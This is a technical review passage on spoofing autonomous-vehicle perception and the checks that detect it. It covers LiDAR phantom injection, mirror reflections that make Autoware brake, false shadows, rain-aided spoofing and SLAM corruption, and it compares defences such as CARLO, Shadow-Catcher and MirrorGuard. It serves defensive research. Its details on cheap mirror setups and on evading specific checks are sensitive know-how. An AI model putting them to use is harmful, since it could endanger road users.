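In an ablation of ground-truth sampling, researchers would train the same detector on the same data with and without it, repeat the training several times to average out chance differences, and test all the trained detectors on injected vehicles. No published study appears to have done this.

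To compare how readily the versions accept phantoms, the researchers would need to set each one's confidence threshold so that all of them found the same share of real cars. Otherwise, a detector trained without pasted objects might accept fewer phantoms only because it was less sensitive overall and missed more real cars too. If it still accepted fewer phantoms with the thresholds matched, ground-truth sampling, which pastes the objects in, would be a likely cause of the difference.

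Hu and colleagues trained four versions of a detector that would suit such a test, but measured only their ordinary accuracy. The version trained without pasted objects scored 31.3, and ordinary pasting raised the score to 33.5. Removing pasted objects that should have been hidden gave 32.9, while removing the real points in front of them instead gave 34.0. Running all four versions on injected vehicles would show whether pasting makes a detector more likely to accept phantoms, and whether more realistic pasting changes that.

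Training without ground-truth sampling might barely reduce accuracy on some datasets. On nuScenes, Zhan and colleagues' CenterPoint scored 59.4 without it and 59.5 with it. On the smaller KITTI dataset, ground-truth sampling raised the SECOND detector's accuracy from 77.8 to 81.4 for cars and from 56.5 to 65.3 for cyclists. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) tested detectors on unfamiliar datasets and found that the sampling made them less adaptable for some classes. Removing it could at best help a detector reject flawed copies, not exact ones.

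## Checking a single scan or image for physical plausibility

A spoofing check can compare each detected object with what physics allows. A solid object stops the beams that hit it, so no returns should come from the space behind it. The number of returns depends on the object's size and distance, and each return gets weaker with distance. Injected points often break one of these rules because the attacker adds them without putting anything solid on the road.

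Brightness is the least dependable of these clues. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (*Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*) model a return's power in dry air as proportional to the surface's reflectivity divided by the square of its distance. A surface 24 metres away therefore returns one-ninth as much power as an equally reflective one at 8 metres, but it would return the same power if it were nine times as reflective. Hu, Liu and colleagues (*Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024) also consider brightness unreliable, because a surface's material, size and roughness all affect it. The main checks therefore rely on where the points are.

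### A car 8 metres ahead

Suppose a detector reports a car that starts 8 metres ahead and ends at 12 metres. The car is 1.5 metres high, and the LiDAR is 1.73 metres above the road. One return in that direction comes from the road surface 16 metres away. The beam sloped down to that point, so it was 87 centimetres above the road at 8 metres and 43 centimetres at 12 metres. It therefore passed through the space that the car supposedly fills.

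One such return is weak evidence, since the beam may have passed through a window or the detector may have drawn its box too large. Counting these returns gives stronger evidence. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) found in *Shadow-Catcher* that cars 5 to 10 metres away in the KITTI driving data gave 2,040 returns on average. If an attacker supplies only 200 points, about 1,840 beams that a real car would have stopped continue to the road. By the geometry above, about two in five of them hit the road underneath the supposed car and the remaining 1,100 or so land behind it, so about 54 per cent of all returns in that direction come from behind the supposed car. If a real car let 60 beams through its windows, the share would be about 3 per cent.

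The LiDARs in these studies normally keep only the strongest return from each beam, so every false point replaces a genuine one. If an attacker placed all 2,040 points of the fake car correctly, the scan would contain no returns from behind it.

### Beams that pass through an object

A car close to the sensor should be missing most of its points only if something in front of it blocks them. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that detectors ignore this principle. Detectors learn to recognise cars that are mostly hidden behind others, even though such a car may return only a few dozen points. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN reported every one as a car, nearly always with about the same confidence as before. The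 result was the same for 100 cars moved from more than 30 metres away. The researchers then built a check based on the principle.

The researchers could therefore attack a detector without any knowledge of it. In tests on about 15,000 KITTI scans, with nearly all the points added digitally, sparse copies with more than 60 points succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on all three detectors. Retraining on scans that contained phantoms helped little. PointPillars still accepted 70.1 per cent of the phantoms, down from 83.6 per cent, and its accuracy on the hardest real cars fell by more than 10 per cent.

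Their defence, CARLO, checks each box the detector reports. It first calculates the share of returns from behind the box, which takes about 5 milliseconds. A very high share marks the car as fake and a very low one marks it as genuine. Returns from the road make intermediate shares ambiguous. CARLO runs a second test only on these ambiguous boxes, because the test takes about 100 milliseconds per car. It divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and marks a cell as free if a beam has crossed it. A real car blocks beams from reaching most of its box, while a sparse fake lets them cross most of it.

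Sun and colleagues also built the principle into the detector, in a design called sequential view fusion. Before the detector runs, a network scores each point using the view from the sensor's position, where missing points and gaps are easier to recognise. This reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for CARLO. But it requires retraining the detector, and it lowered PointPillars' accuracy on moderately difficult cars from 76.9 to 74.1.

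### The shadow behind an object

CARLO works poorly for pedestrians. When Hau and colleagues tested it on 60 pedestrians, most had no free cells in their bounding boxes, whether they used all of a pedestrian's points or only 60 points. Their own check, Shadow-Catcher, examines the area behind the object instead.

It draws lines from the sensor past the edges of the box to find where the shadow should be. For an object lower than the sensor, the shadow's length is

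l = d·h/(H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h its height and H the height of the sensor. The car in the example should cast a shadow 12 × 1.5/(1.73 − 1.5) = 78 metres long. Shadow-Catcher looks for points in the lowest 20 centimetres of that region, where there would be road returns if nothing stood in the way. Points near the centre line and close to the object count most, because stray points usually lie near the edges. The result is a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.2 marks the shadow as abnormal.

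The score is an average over the points, so one badly placed point in an otherwise empty shadow can give a real car the maximum score. An attacker could use this to make the vehicle ignore a real object. A second program therefore examines every abnormal shadow. The road behind a phantom still produces many clusters of points, while the shadow of a real object stays mostly empty even after an attacker adds a few. The program distinguished the two with about 96 per cent accuracy.

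### Density in small parts of an object

The average KITTI car had 2,040 points at 5 to 10 metres, 405 at 15 to 20 metres and 36 at 45 to 50 metres. A phantom with 60 points at 8 metres has about as many as a real car some 40 metres away. A fixed limit on the number of points would catch it, but would also flag nearby cars that are partly hidden.

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, trained a network to handle this overlap. They divided each scan into columns one metre square and marked a column as real if it touched a labelled object. The network learned to predict this mark from the positions, brightness and distances of the points in the column. When a detector reports an object, the network classifies each column that the object touches. In one setting, the defence deletes the object if half or fewer of its columns are classified as real.

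Judging small parts makes sense because an attacker usually arranges points to raise the detector's confidence in the whole object, so the individual parts may still look wrong. The network doesn't need examples of forged cars, but a forged part with the right shape and density would probably pass the check.

### Phantoms in camera images

A projected picture of a pedestrian or road sign has no returns to count, so a camera check has to use other evidence. *Phantom of the ADAS* showed that such images could fool two commercial driver-assistance systems, Tesla's and Mobileye's. In one test, a Tesla Model X slowed from 29 to 23 kilometres an hour for a pedestrian projected onto the road.

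The same researchers developed GhostBusters, which uses four small neural networks to check an object and a fifth to combine their outputs into a decision. The first checks whether the object is unnaturally bright, the second whether its surroundings make sense, and the third whether its surface shows bricks or leaves where there should be a plain sign. The fourth checks for depth using shifts in the picture between successive frames, so GhostBusters isn't strictly a single-image check. A sign projected onto a smooth wall may pass the surface check but could still fail the check on its surroundings if no real sign would stand there.

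### How well the checks performed

The table gives each team's own results.

| Check | Test data | Fakes caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO, Sun and colleagues | KITTI scans with a fake car 5–8 m ahead | About 95% | At most 0.5% of flagged objects were real | 8.5 ms per car |
| Shadow-Catcher, Hau and colleagues | 600 KITTI scans with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5–8 m ahead | 94% | 6.9% of real objects | 3–21 ms per object |
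| "Wraith" defence, Xiao and colleagues | KITTI scans with fake cars from three attacks | At least 70% in most cases | No rate given; detectors' accuracy without attacks rose by 0.3–1.7 points | 9 ms per scan in Apollo |
| GhostBusters, *Phantom of the ADAS* | 5,108 images of real and projected road signs | 99.4% | None | 1.2 ms per sign |

The false-alarm figures aren't comparable. CARLO's is low partly because every test scan contained a phantom. If the detector accepted eight in ten of those phantoms, the reported rates would be consistent with one false alarm about every 26 seconds at ten scans a second. Shadow-Catcher's figure of 6.9 per cent is a share of all real objects. Hau and colleagues counted about five objects per scan in a sample of the same data, so this is about one false alarm every three scans, before the second program corrects some of them. For GhostBusters, the researchers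 chose a decision threshold that produced no false alarms and recorded all the images at night.

Sun and colleagues found that CARLO's false alarms all involved cars at least 40 metres away, and argued that these would not affect the vehicle's immediate driving, but that depends on the vehicle's speed. With the default values in Autoware's stopping-distance formula, a vehicle travelling at 54 kilometres an hour needs about 55 metres to stop, so a stationary car 40 metres ahead is too close.

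Xiao and colleagues re-tested the two older LiDAR checks alongside their own. When they compared defences that reduced accuracy on attack-free scans by similar amounts, the best earlier one removed fewer than 30 per cent of the forged cars. CARLO did best against the attack that Sun and colleagues had designed it to stop. At its recommended threshold of 0.2, Shadow-Catcher reduced PointPillars' accuracy on attack-free scans from 72.3 to 50.6. Xiao and colleagues apparently deleted every object above the threshold without using the second program, so this may overstate the loss of accuracy.

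Processing a scan took 0.06 seconds without a defence, 0.5 seconds with CARLO's first test and 2.5 seconds with its second. The "Wraith" defence initially took at least 1.3 seconds, but its developers cut the time it added in Apollo to 9 milliseconds by processing only the columns they needed. These times seem to depend as much on the programming as on the method.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their defence in a closed-loop simulation with Apollo. The share of phantoms that Apollo's detector accepted fell from 54 per cent to zero with the defence. The vehicle braked sharply for a phantom in 2 of 15 runs without the defence and in none of 15 with it, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

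### Attackers who know the rules

All three LiDAR teams tried to defeat their own checks. Sun and colleagues arranged points to make the detector draw a smaller box with less free space inside it, but the box hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues optimised phantoms to fool both PointPillars and their own network. The defence reduced the success rate from 45 per cent to between 12 and 22 per cent, depending on the version. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to make the typical empty shadow of a real object look like a phantom's.

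These tests limited the attacker to about 200 points, which was realistic for the equipment of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that about 1,500 well-placed points would make a phantom indistinguishable from a real car at this level, and thought it safer for the vehicle to brake in that case. Sato and colleagues have since injected several times as many points into a VLP-16, so the results in the table are of little use for judging phantoms on a sensor that is as easy to spoof. They are more relevant to newer LiDARs with random timing.

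Hu, Liu and colleagues object that checks of this kind assume the point cloud can be trusted, so an attacker who keeps the points in the right relationship to each other can evade them. They propose checking each return before it becomes a point, using its Doppler shift, the change in the light's frequency caused by motion. The vehicle's own returning light has a different shift from light that comes straight from an attacker's laser. Their experiments suggest that a LiDAR with minor modifications could measure the shift.

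Images have a similar problem. *PHANTOM* (2025) found that anamorphic pictures, which look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, fooled camera detectors of several designs. Training on examples can't cover every possible shape and angle. Such a picture may also give off no light of its own, which would remove one of the clues that GhostBusters uses.

### False shadows and wet roads

An empty region on the road doesn't prove that an object is casting a shadow. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a flat mirror sheet on a road. The sheet deflected the beams away from the sensor and left a gap in the point cloud. PointPillars detected a car there in every scan from 10 metres and in 98 per cent of scans from 15 metres, but detected nothing from 5, 20 or 25 metres. The attack, which they call Shadow Hack, creates a phantom object without spoofing any returns.

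The cause is the training data. The people who labelled KITTI also drew boxes around hidden cars, and 332 of its 28,242 labelled cars have no points. The false shadow didn't fool versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft data, where every labelled object has at least one point. It also didn't fool PointRCNN, which builds its detections from individual points.

A simple defence is to count the points in each detected box and reject boxes with too few. With suitable settings, this removed the phantom from all 111 scans in which the attack had succeeded, and it barely changed accuracy on ordinary KITTI data. But the minimum was never set above 20 points, so Sun and colleagues' 60-point phantoms would pass. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test Shadow-Catcher, which checks for an empty shadow behind an object, but a surface that returns nothing could in principle create that shadow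 behind a few injected points.

Rain can produce the same gap without an attack. A thin film of water makes the road reflect like a mirror, and Capraru and colleagues report that in heavy rain more than 90 per cent of the road returns beyond 12 metres disappear. In the example of the car 8 metres ahead, about 110 returns would remain behind the phantom instead of 1,100, and their share would fall from 54 to about 11 per cent.

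Capraru and colleagues report that, in rain, phantoms at least 10 metres away had at most about 10 per cent of the relevant points behind them, and usually none if the attacker injected 20 points or fewer. These levels are far too low for CARLO to flag the phantoms as fake. Shadow-Catcher accepted phantoms as genuine because it couldn't distinguish wet asphalt from a shadow. Injecting 10 to 20 well-chosen points was enough to make several detectors report a car. Rain also shortens an attacker's range, but the researchers calculated that the range stayed at 6 metres or more.

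### Real objects that break the rules

Some real obstacles let light through, so the test could mistake them for phantoms. Glass can transmit a beam or deflect it away from the sensor, so a glass door may return few points while the room behind it returns many. If the wires of a fence cover a tenth of its area, about 90 per cent of the beams pass through, a larger share than for the 200-point phantom in the example. CARLO avoids much of this problem by checking only boxes that a detector has labelled as cars. The problem would be more serious if engineers applied the same test to unlabelled obstacles, such as the clusters that trigger Autoware's emergency braking.

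Mirrors cause the opposite problem. A reflected car can pass all these checks because it can have the right density and an empty space behind it.

Distant objects return too few points for a reliable judgement. Pedestrians in the KITTI dataset returned an average of 455 points at 5 to 10 metres, but only 16 at 45 to 50 metres. Rain also reduces the number of points from nearer objects. Capraru and colleagues found that a target 13 metres away returned about 100 points in moderate rain and 50 in very heavy rain. A density check trained in dry weather could wrongly flag such a target as spoofed.

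Partly hidden people and people standing close to other objects are harder still. Hau and colleagues examined 607 real objects and couldn't identify a shadow for 4 of the 45 pedestrians, compared with 5 of the 444 cars. One reason is that when a person stands in front of a parked vehicle, the vehicle's returns appear where the shadow should be. They consider such false alarms less serious, because the check would still accept the larger object behind. That helps if both are in the approaching vehicle's path, but accepting a parked van isn't enough when a pedestrian steps into the lane from beside it, because the van isn't in the way.

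Xiao and colleagues also argue that deleting a real object by mistake in an occasional scan should do little harm, because a typical tracker adds an object after 6 consecutive detections but drops it only after 60 misses, or two seconds at 30 images a second. This holds for intermittent errors, but a pedestrian who stays half hidden, or a fence that always lets the beams through, can fail the same check in scan after scan, and the tracker may never add it.

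## Mirror reflections: genuine pulses that show an obstacle in the wrong place

A car reflected in a mirror passes the density and shadow checks, and its light is genuine too. The LiDAR receives its own pulse with a correct travel time, and only the car's reported position is wrong.

### Where the phantom appears

A LiDAR calculates distance as if the pulse travelled in a straight line. Suppose a pulse hits a mirror 5 metres away, bounces to a parked car 4 metres from the mirror, and returns the same way. The pulse covers 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds, so the sensor reports a surface 9 metres away in the direction it fired. That point is 4 metres behind the mirror, where the road may be empty.

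Other beams that take this route follow the same rule, so together they form a copy of the car. For a flat mirror, the copy of a real point q appears at

q′ = q − 2((q − m)·n)n

where m is any point on the mirror and n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to its surface. The term (q − m)·n is the distance from q to the mirror's plane, so the formula moves each point straight through the plane to the same distance on the other side. A car door 3 metres in front of the plane appears 3 metres behind it.

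The copied car blocks the copied background, as a real car would. If the mirror and the car stand still, the copy also stays in one place as the vehicle drives past. A LiDAR can also register a reflection of the vehicle that carries it, and that phantom moves smoothly without changing shape.

Experiments confirm that authentication at the sensor doesn't help. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) produced mirror ghosts on four LiDARs, including two with random timing and one with pulse fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128. Outdoors, they swung a full-length mirror beside the route of an electric wheelchair carrying the AT128. The ghost points caused typical position errors of 3.5 to 6 metres in three programs that estimate position by matching scans.

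A reflecting surface and its ghost can each leave a peak in the full received signal. *Ghost-FWL* provides 24,412 frames of such signals from ten scenes, with each peak labelled as object, glass, ghost or noise. Recording these signals required direct access to the LiDAR's internal electronics, because commercial sensors typically output only the points.

### A car that stopped for its own reflection

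In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) mounted square mirror tiles on a board at the corner of a campus intersection. The materials cost about 60 dollars. A Kia Soul with a 128-beam LiDAR on its roof approached from 20 metres away at 8 kilometres an hour and turned past the board. The mirror reflected some of the beams onto the side of the car, so the phantom obstacle in its path was a copy of the car.

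With two mirror tiles, Autoware's object detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74 per cent. The mirror's size determined how many points the phantom had, and its angle determined where and when the phantom appeared.

The researchers then set up six tiles and let Autoware drive. With the mirror at 30 degrees, the phantom appeared less than 3 metres away and the car stopped abruptly near the end of the turn. At 45 degrees it stopped partway through the turn. At 60 degrees it stopped before the turn began, although the detector had labelled the obstacle as unknown. The project's *Research Summary* reports that every mirror configuration caused a perception failure, within a range of 3 to 8 metres. Yahia and colleagues report a stop in every successful attack but not the number of attempts, so it isn't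 clear how often a vehicle would stop.

A mirror can also hide an obstacle. In separate tests, a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles. The mirror sent the beams to the road surface instead, and Autoware's map showed free space where the cone stood.

Yahia and colleagues also simulated a rear-end crash, in which the attacked car braked from over 25 kilometres an hour to a stop in about a second. The simulation is weaker evidence than the road tests because it scattered random points around a predicted position instead of tracing the beams. The formula for the phantom's sideways position also contains tan 2θ, where θ is the mirror's angle, which is undefined at 45 degrees, one of the three angles tested.

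### How *MirrorGuard* recognises a reflection

*MirrorGuard*, published in November 2026, is a software filter that relies on the mirror also appearing in the scan. The mirror is an opaque board, so it would hide a real car standing where the phantom appears. The points therefore describe an impossible scene, even though the travel time of each pulse is correct.

The filter uses three physical facts. The first is that a beam must cross the board to produce a phantom point. With the sensor at the origin and the reported point at p, the beam reaches the board's plane after a fraction

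λ = (m·n)/(p·n)

of the reported distance. The point can be a reflection only if λ is between 0 and 1 and the crossing lies within the board's edges. In the example above, λ is 5/9.

The second fact is that the board is opaque, so no direct return can come from behind it. The third is that the light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, the returning power is ρ² times what it would be with a perfect mirror.

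The recorded phantoms had only 14 to 17 per cent of the brightness of other surfaces at the same distance. Much of this darkness probably comes from the reflected car, because a mirror that reflects 90 per cent of the light would still leave 81 per cent after two reflections. The mirror would have to reflect only about 40 per cent for mirror losses alone to explain the darkness. Even a white parked car, which looks bright to people, had a reflection with only 13.5 per cent of the background's brightness.

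The filter isn't given mirror locations in advance, so it searches each scan for them. It removes the road surface, groups the remaining returns and looks for flat, upright groups of at least 80 returns between 2 and 18 metres away. A suspected mirror must also be at least three times as bright as its surroundings at the same distance. The real boards were 4.4 to 13.4 times as bright. The filter then looks behind the board for groups with at least half of their points inside the board's outline, as seen from the sensor.

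One scan isn't enough to confirm a phantom, because other surfaces can resemble a mirror and the board's edges are uncertain. The filter tracks each suspicious group from scan to scan and normally confirms it after four observations. Brighter groups require more, although a separate rule can confirm some small groups sooner. The filter then deletes the group and nearby dark returns at similar distances. If the phantom briefly goes undetected, the filter predicts its position and keeps deleting it. Object detectors and the occupancy grid receive only the cleaned point cloud.

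The filter delays all returns from directions that a suspected mirror covers, because a phantom's first returns could otherwise reach the planner before the filter confirms the phantom. In the closed-loop tests, the delayed returns reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after their scan, and other returns after 0.13 seconds. A car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour covers 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds.

On the real recordings, few returns had to wait (about 5 per cent), but the delay raised the share of removed phantom returns only slightly, from 94.92 to 96.31 per cent. If a pedestrian stepped in front of the board, their returns would reach the planner about 0.6 seconds late, and the experiments didn't measure the effect of that.

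The table shows how much the tests contribute on the real recordings, with precision counted per deleted return.

| Tests used | Phantom returns removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Beam crosses a suspected board | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| Beam crosses a suspected board that is opaque | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Full filter | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Full filter without the darkness tests | 89.2% | 97.8% |

### Results on recordings and in simulated driving

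The nine real recordings come from Yahia and colleagues' campus site and cover three mirror sizes at three angles. The developers labelled the phantom's returns by hand in 224 scans. *MirrorGuard* removed 96.31 per cent of these returns at 98.30 per cent precision and wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million others. It began deleting the phantom by the second labelled scan that contained it.

Without the filter, CenterPoint labelled the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans. The phantom's highest score was 0.705, about the same as the median of 0.70 for real objects, so a higher score threshold wouldn't have separated the two. The clustering program, which doesn't need to recognise an object, caused more trouble. With the largest mirror, it led Autoware to track a phantom in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans, compared with 1 when the filter was on. With the filter on, CenterPoint still detected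 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected without it.

In the closed-loop tests, Autoware drove a simulated car past a mirror at two angles. Some further runs at 45 degrees included a second car following behind.

| Condition | Stops at 45° | Stops at 60° | Rear-end crashes at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror, filter on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Board with its reflection switched off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
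| Mirror, no filter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Mirror, filter on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Every stop lasted less than two seconds, and the median at 45 degrees was 0.88 seconds. That was still long enough for a crash, because the following car took 1.75 seconds to react. The ten runs in each condition differed only in when the software started, so they don't show how the filter would perform in different situations.

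Higher speeds give the filter fewer scans to work with. On a simulated straight road, it removed at least 99.5 per cent of the phantom's returns at 20 and 30 kilometres an hour. At 35 kilometres an hour, with the mirror at 45 or 60 degrees, it missed the phantom in one of the five drives at each angle. Each missed phantom appeared in only three scans, one fewer than the filter normally needs. Autoware's tracker reported these phantoms at most once, so they might not have affected the driving much. Every phantom the tracker reported in this test was at least 5.9 metres to the side of the car's path, so the results don't show whether the car would have braked.

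### An attacker who knows the filter

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows every rule and setting, and could try to evade the darkness tests by making the phantom brighter. When the phantom was about twice as bright as recorded, *MirrorGuard* still removed 89.3 per cent of the phantom's returns in the real recordings and 81.6 per cent in simulation. The car didn't stop in any of ten closed-loop runs.

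Engineers can also switch the darkness tests off. With them off, the filter removed 89.2 per cent of the phantom's returns in the real recordings, even when the developers made those returns 100 times brighter. This setting protects against bright phantoms but leaves more of an ordinary phantom in place.

An attacker might instead place the phantom next to a real object so that the filter deletes both. In simulation, the filter deleted at most 7.2 per cent of a pedestrian's returns and 1.2 per cent of a car's. Making the board harder to find weakened the filter moderately. It still removed 89 per cent of the phantom when the developers deleted three-quarters of the board's returns from the recordings.

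These tests don't cover every mirror an attacker could use. The filter is designed for boards large enough to look flat and bright against their surroundings, and for phantoms that are not too far behind the board and stay in view over consecutive scans. An attacker who knows these conditions could try to violate one of them, although a phantom that appears too briefly may not make the vehicle brake.

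### Comparison with earlier checks

The developers re-tested three earlier spoofing checks on 191 phantoms from the real recordings. Two of them, CARLO, which looks for beams that pass through an object, and ADoPT, which looks for inconsistencies over time, missed all 191. With a larger, car-sized box, CARLO caught two. These misses make sense because the phantoms are reflections of a solid car.

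Shadow-Catcher, which looks for an empty area behind an object, flagged 68.1 per cent of the phantoms at one setting, but it also flagged every real vehicle at similar distances. The vehicles in that comparison were simulated but the phantoms were recorded, and the developers reimplemented all three checks from published descriptions. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the general result that these checks don't work against mirrors.

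Brightness alone doesn't reliably separate phantom returns from other returns. A check that treats bright returns as suspicious would rate a phantom return as more suspicious than another return only 13 per cent of the time. Treating dark returns as suspicious would raise that figure to 88 per cent, but at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of other returns, this check catches only 59 per cent of phantom returns. Scans in these recordings have about 105,000 returns each, so the check would also flag roughly 5,000 returns per scan that aren't part of the phantom.

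### Comparison with learned filters

The developers also trained five published models to recognise phantom returns. For each test, they trained a model on seven of the nine recordings, used an eighth to set its threshold, and tested it on the ninth. For the unfamiliar angles, they excluded all recordings at the tested angle from training. Each cell gives the share of phantom returns removed, followed by precision.

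| Filter | Familiar angles | Unfamiliar angles (30° and 60°) | Set up in simulation, tested on real data | CPU time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MirrorGuard* | 96.3%; 98.3% | 96.6%; 99.0% | 96.3%; 98.3% | 59 ms |
| LMNet | 98.4%; 97.2% | 50.0%; 97.9% | 3.1%; 2.9% | 523 ms |
| SalsaNext | 88.8%; 99.2% | 60.9%; 91.1% | 56.1%; 0.9% | 287 ms |
| WeatherNet | 70.2%; 62.5% | 23.9%; 43.5% | 0.1%; 1.5% | 664 ms |
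| LightGBM | 55.8%; 34.8% | 9.3%; 7.6% | 21.7%; 0.9% | 196 ms |
| PointNet | 47.8%; 43.8% | 5.5%; 5.4% | 32.1%; 0.7% | 618 ms |

LMNet, which compares the current scan with eight earlier ones, performed about as well as the physics-based filter on familiar angles. It removed slightly more of the phantom, but with slightly lower precision. A learned filter can therefore remove phantoms effectively when its training data cover the situation.

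LMNet also kept its recall at 45 degrees after training only on 30 and 60 degrees, but its recall fell to 50 per cent when the test angle lay outside its training range. Simulation didn't make up for the missing data. All five models found at least 96.6 per cent of phantom returns in new simulated drives, but on the real recordings most of the returns they deleted were genuine.

The models tested on unfamiliar angles were trained on only five recordings, all from the same site. A larger and more varied collection might narrow the gap.

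The physics-based filter's design also drew partly on the known attack. Its developers based the rule for small groups on the characteristics of Yahia and colleagues' attack and took the simulated brightness of mirrors and phantoms from real measurements. Without that rule and a second one for sparse groups, the filter still removed 94.1 per cent of the phantom's returns in the real recordings, so most of its performance doesn't depend on those two rules.

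### Other mirrors and ordinary glass

All the real attack recordings come from one site, one type of LiDAR and a car moving at about 8 kilometres an hour in clear weather. Nobody has yet tested *MirrorGuard* while it controlled a real vehicle. It covers only flat, stationary mirrors, not curved mirrors or the swinging mirror that Nagata and colleagues used. They describe filtering ghosts from moving mirrors as an open problem. *MirrorGuard* also doesn't address mirrors that hide real objects.

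A shop window can produce the same kind of ghost without an attacker. The decision to brake should depend on whether the reflecting surface is opaque, not on whether someone placed it there on purpose, because a point behind glass may be a reflection or a real person. If the glass were bright enough to be mistaken for a mirror and the person wore dark clothing, the filter might delete the person's points.

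In 459 scans from two public recordings of city driving, which included a row of shopfronts, the filter deleted nothing in the vehicle's path. The developers haven't yet run a dedicated test with glass facades or wet roads.

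## Checking consistency over time and turning it into an alarm

*MirrorGuard* normally needs four observations to confirm a phantom. Other spoofing checks rely on time more directly. They predict the next scan from earlier scans and the vehicle's own motion, then compare the prediction with the measurement. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a LiDAR that scans ten times a second moves 1 metre between scans. If one scan puts a parked van 20 metres ahead, the next should put it at 19 metres. A measurement of 19.05 metres leaves a residual of 5 centimetres, which could easily be noise. A residual of 40 centimetres is harder to explain as noise.

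Real objects also have plausible histories. They come into view at the edge of the sensor's range or from behind something else, their parts move together, and they don't vanish while in plain sight. A car that suddenly appears 8 metres ahead on an open road has no such history, even if its shape is realistic.

### Objects that appear from nowhere

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents an early check of this kind, called 3D-TC2. A network named MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict a top-down map of the present moment, with each cell labeled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. An ordinary object detector processes the newest scan. 3D-TC2 then lays each detected box over the predicted map and finds the most common label inside it. If the detector reports a car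 where most cells should be background, 3D-TC2 flags the car.

ADoPT, by Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), estimates how every point moved between successive scans without using an object detector. It does this with a small network that it fits anew while the vehicle is driving. The fitting rewards a close match between the scans and penalises neighbouring points that move in different directions, since points on one object should move together. ADoPT then shifts the points of ten past scans to where they should be now and overlays the newest scan. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. The remaining clusters contain only points from the newest scan, so the past scans don't account for them.

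Cho and colleagues compared both methods with CARLO, the check that counts beams passing through an object. They digitally added fake objects to recordings from the nuScenes driving dataset. The dense fakes had up to 200 points and the sparse ones up to 64. The table gives the share of attacked scans each check flagged and the share of ordinary scans it flagged by mistake.

| Scans flagged | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | CARLO |
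|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fake cars | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 48.0% |
| Dense fake cyclists | 98.3% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| Dense fake pedestrians | 95.2% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary scans, dense test (false alarms) | 4.5% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 47.2% |
| Sparse fake cars | 85.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary scans, sparse test (false alarms) | 9.3% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 47.9% |

CARLO did little better than chance here, although it had caught about 95 per cent of fakes in its developers' own test. 3D-TC2 was good at recognising fake cars but much less reliable with pedestrians. Its result for cyclists, one of its better ones, is also doubtful. In ordinary driving, MotionNet gave the bicycle label to only about 1 per cent of the cells inside nearby boxes that PointPillars had labelled as cyclists. A check that flags a cyclist as fake whenever most cells disagree would therefore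 probably flag many real cyclists too.

Even ADoPT's false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent is high for a car, because at ten scans a second it means one false alarm every 2.2 seconds on average. ADoPT was also slow, taking 2.1 seconds per check. Merging nearby points reduced this to 0.7 seconds, but ADoPT then kept only about 87 per cent of its detection accuracy. For 3D-TC2, You and colleagues estimated only 24 milliseconds per scan, although they took the speeds of its neural networks from other publications.

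The greatest weakness of both experiments is that each phantom appeared in a single scan. If a phantom lasted for a second scan, ADoPT would match the new points to the false ones it had already recorded. The phantoms in *ATLAS* last for 32 scans, long enough to fill the memory of the multi-scan object detectors it tests.

Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately, so that the check always compares new scans with a clean history. This might work against a lasting phantom, but it could make a mistake permanent. If ADoPT wrongly deleted a pedestrian who had just stepped out from behind a van, the pedestrian would be missing from the history and so would look suspicious again in the next scan.

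An attacker could also make the phantom's first appearance believable, for example by having it emerge from behind a real lorry. Some phantoms evade detection without this. ADoPT missed every phantom in the *MirrorGuard* comparison because a reflected car moves as coherently as a real one.

### When the vehicle is wrong about its own position

A prediction also depends on knowing how the vehicle has moved. Many robots work this out by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which matches each scan to earlier ones while building a map. False points can corrupt the matching. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in real-world tests on three SLAM programs.

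In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues strengthened the attack by injecting a false wall that moves back and forth. SLAM programs ignore points that seem to have jumped too far between scans, so the wall moves just slowly enough for the program to keep using its points. In simulation, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a stationary wall. In an indoor test with a real VLP-16, the moving-wall attack succeeded almost every time.

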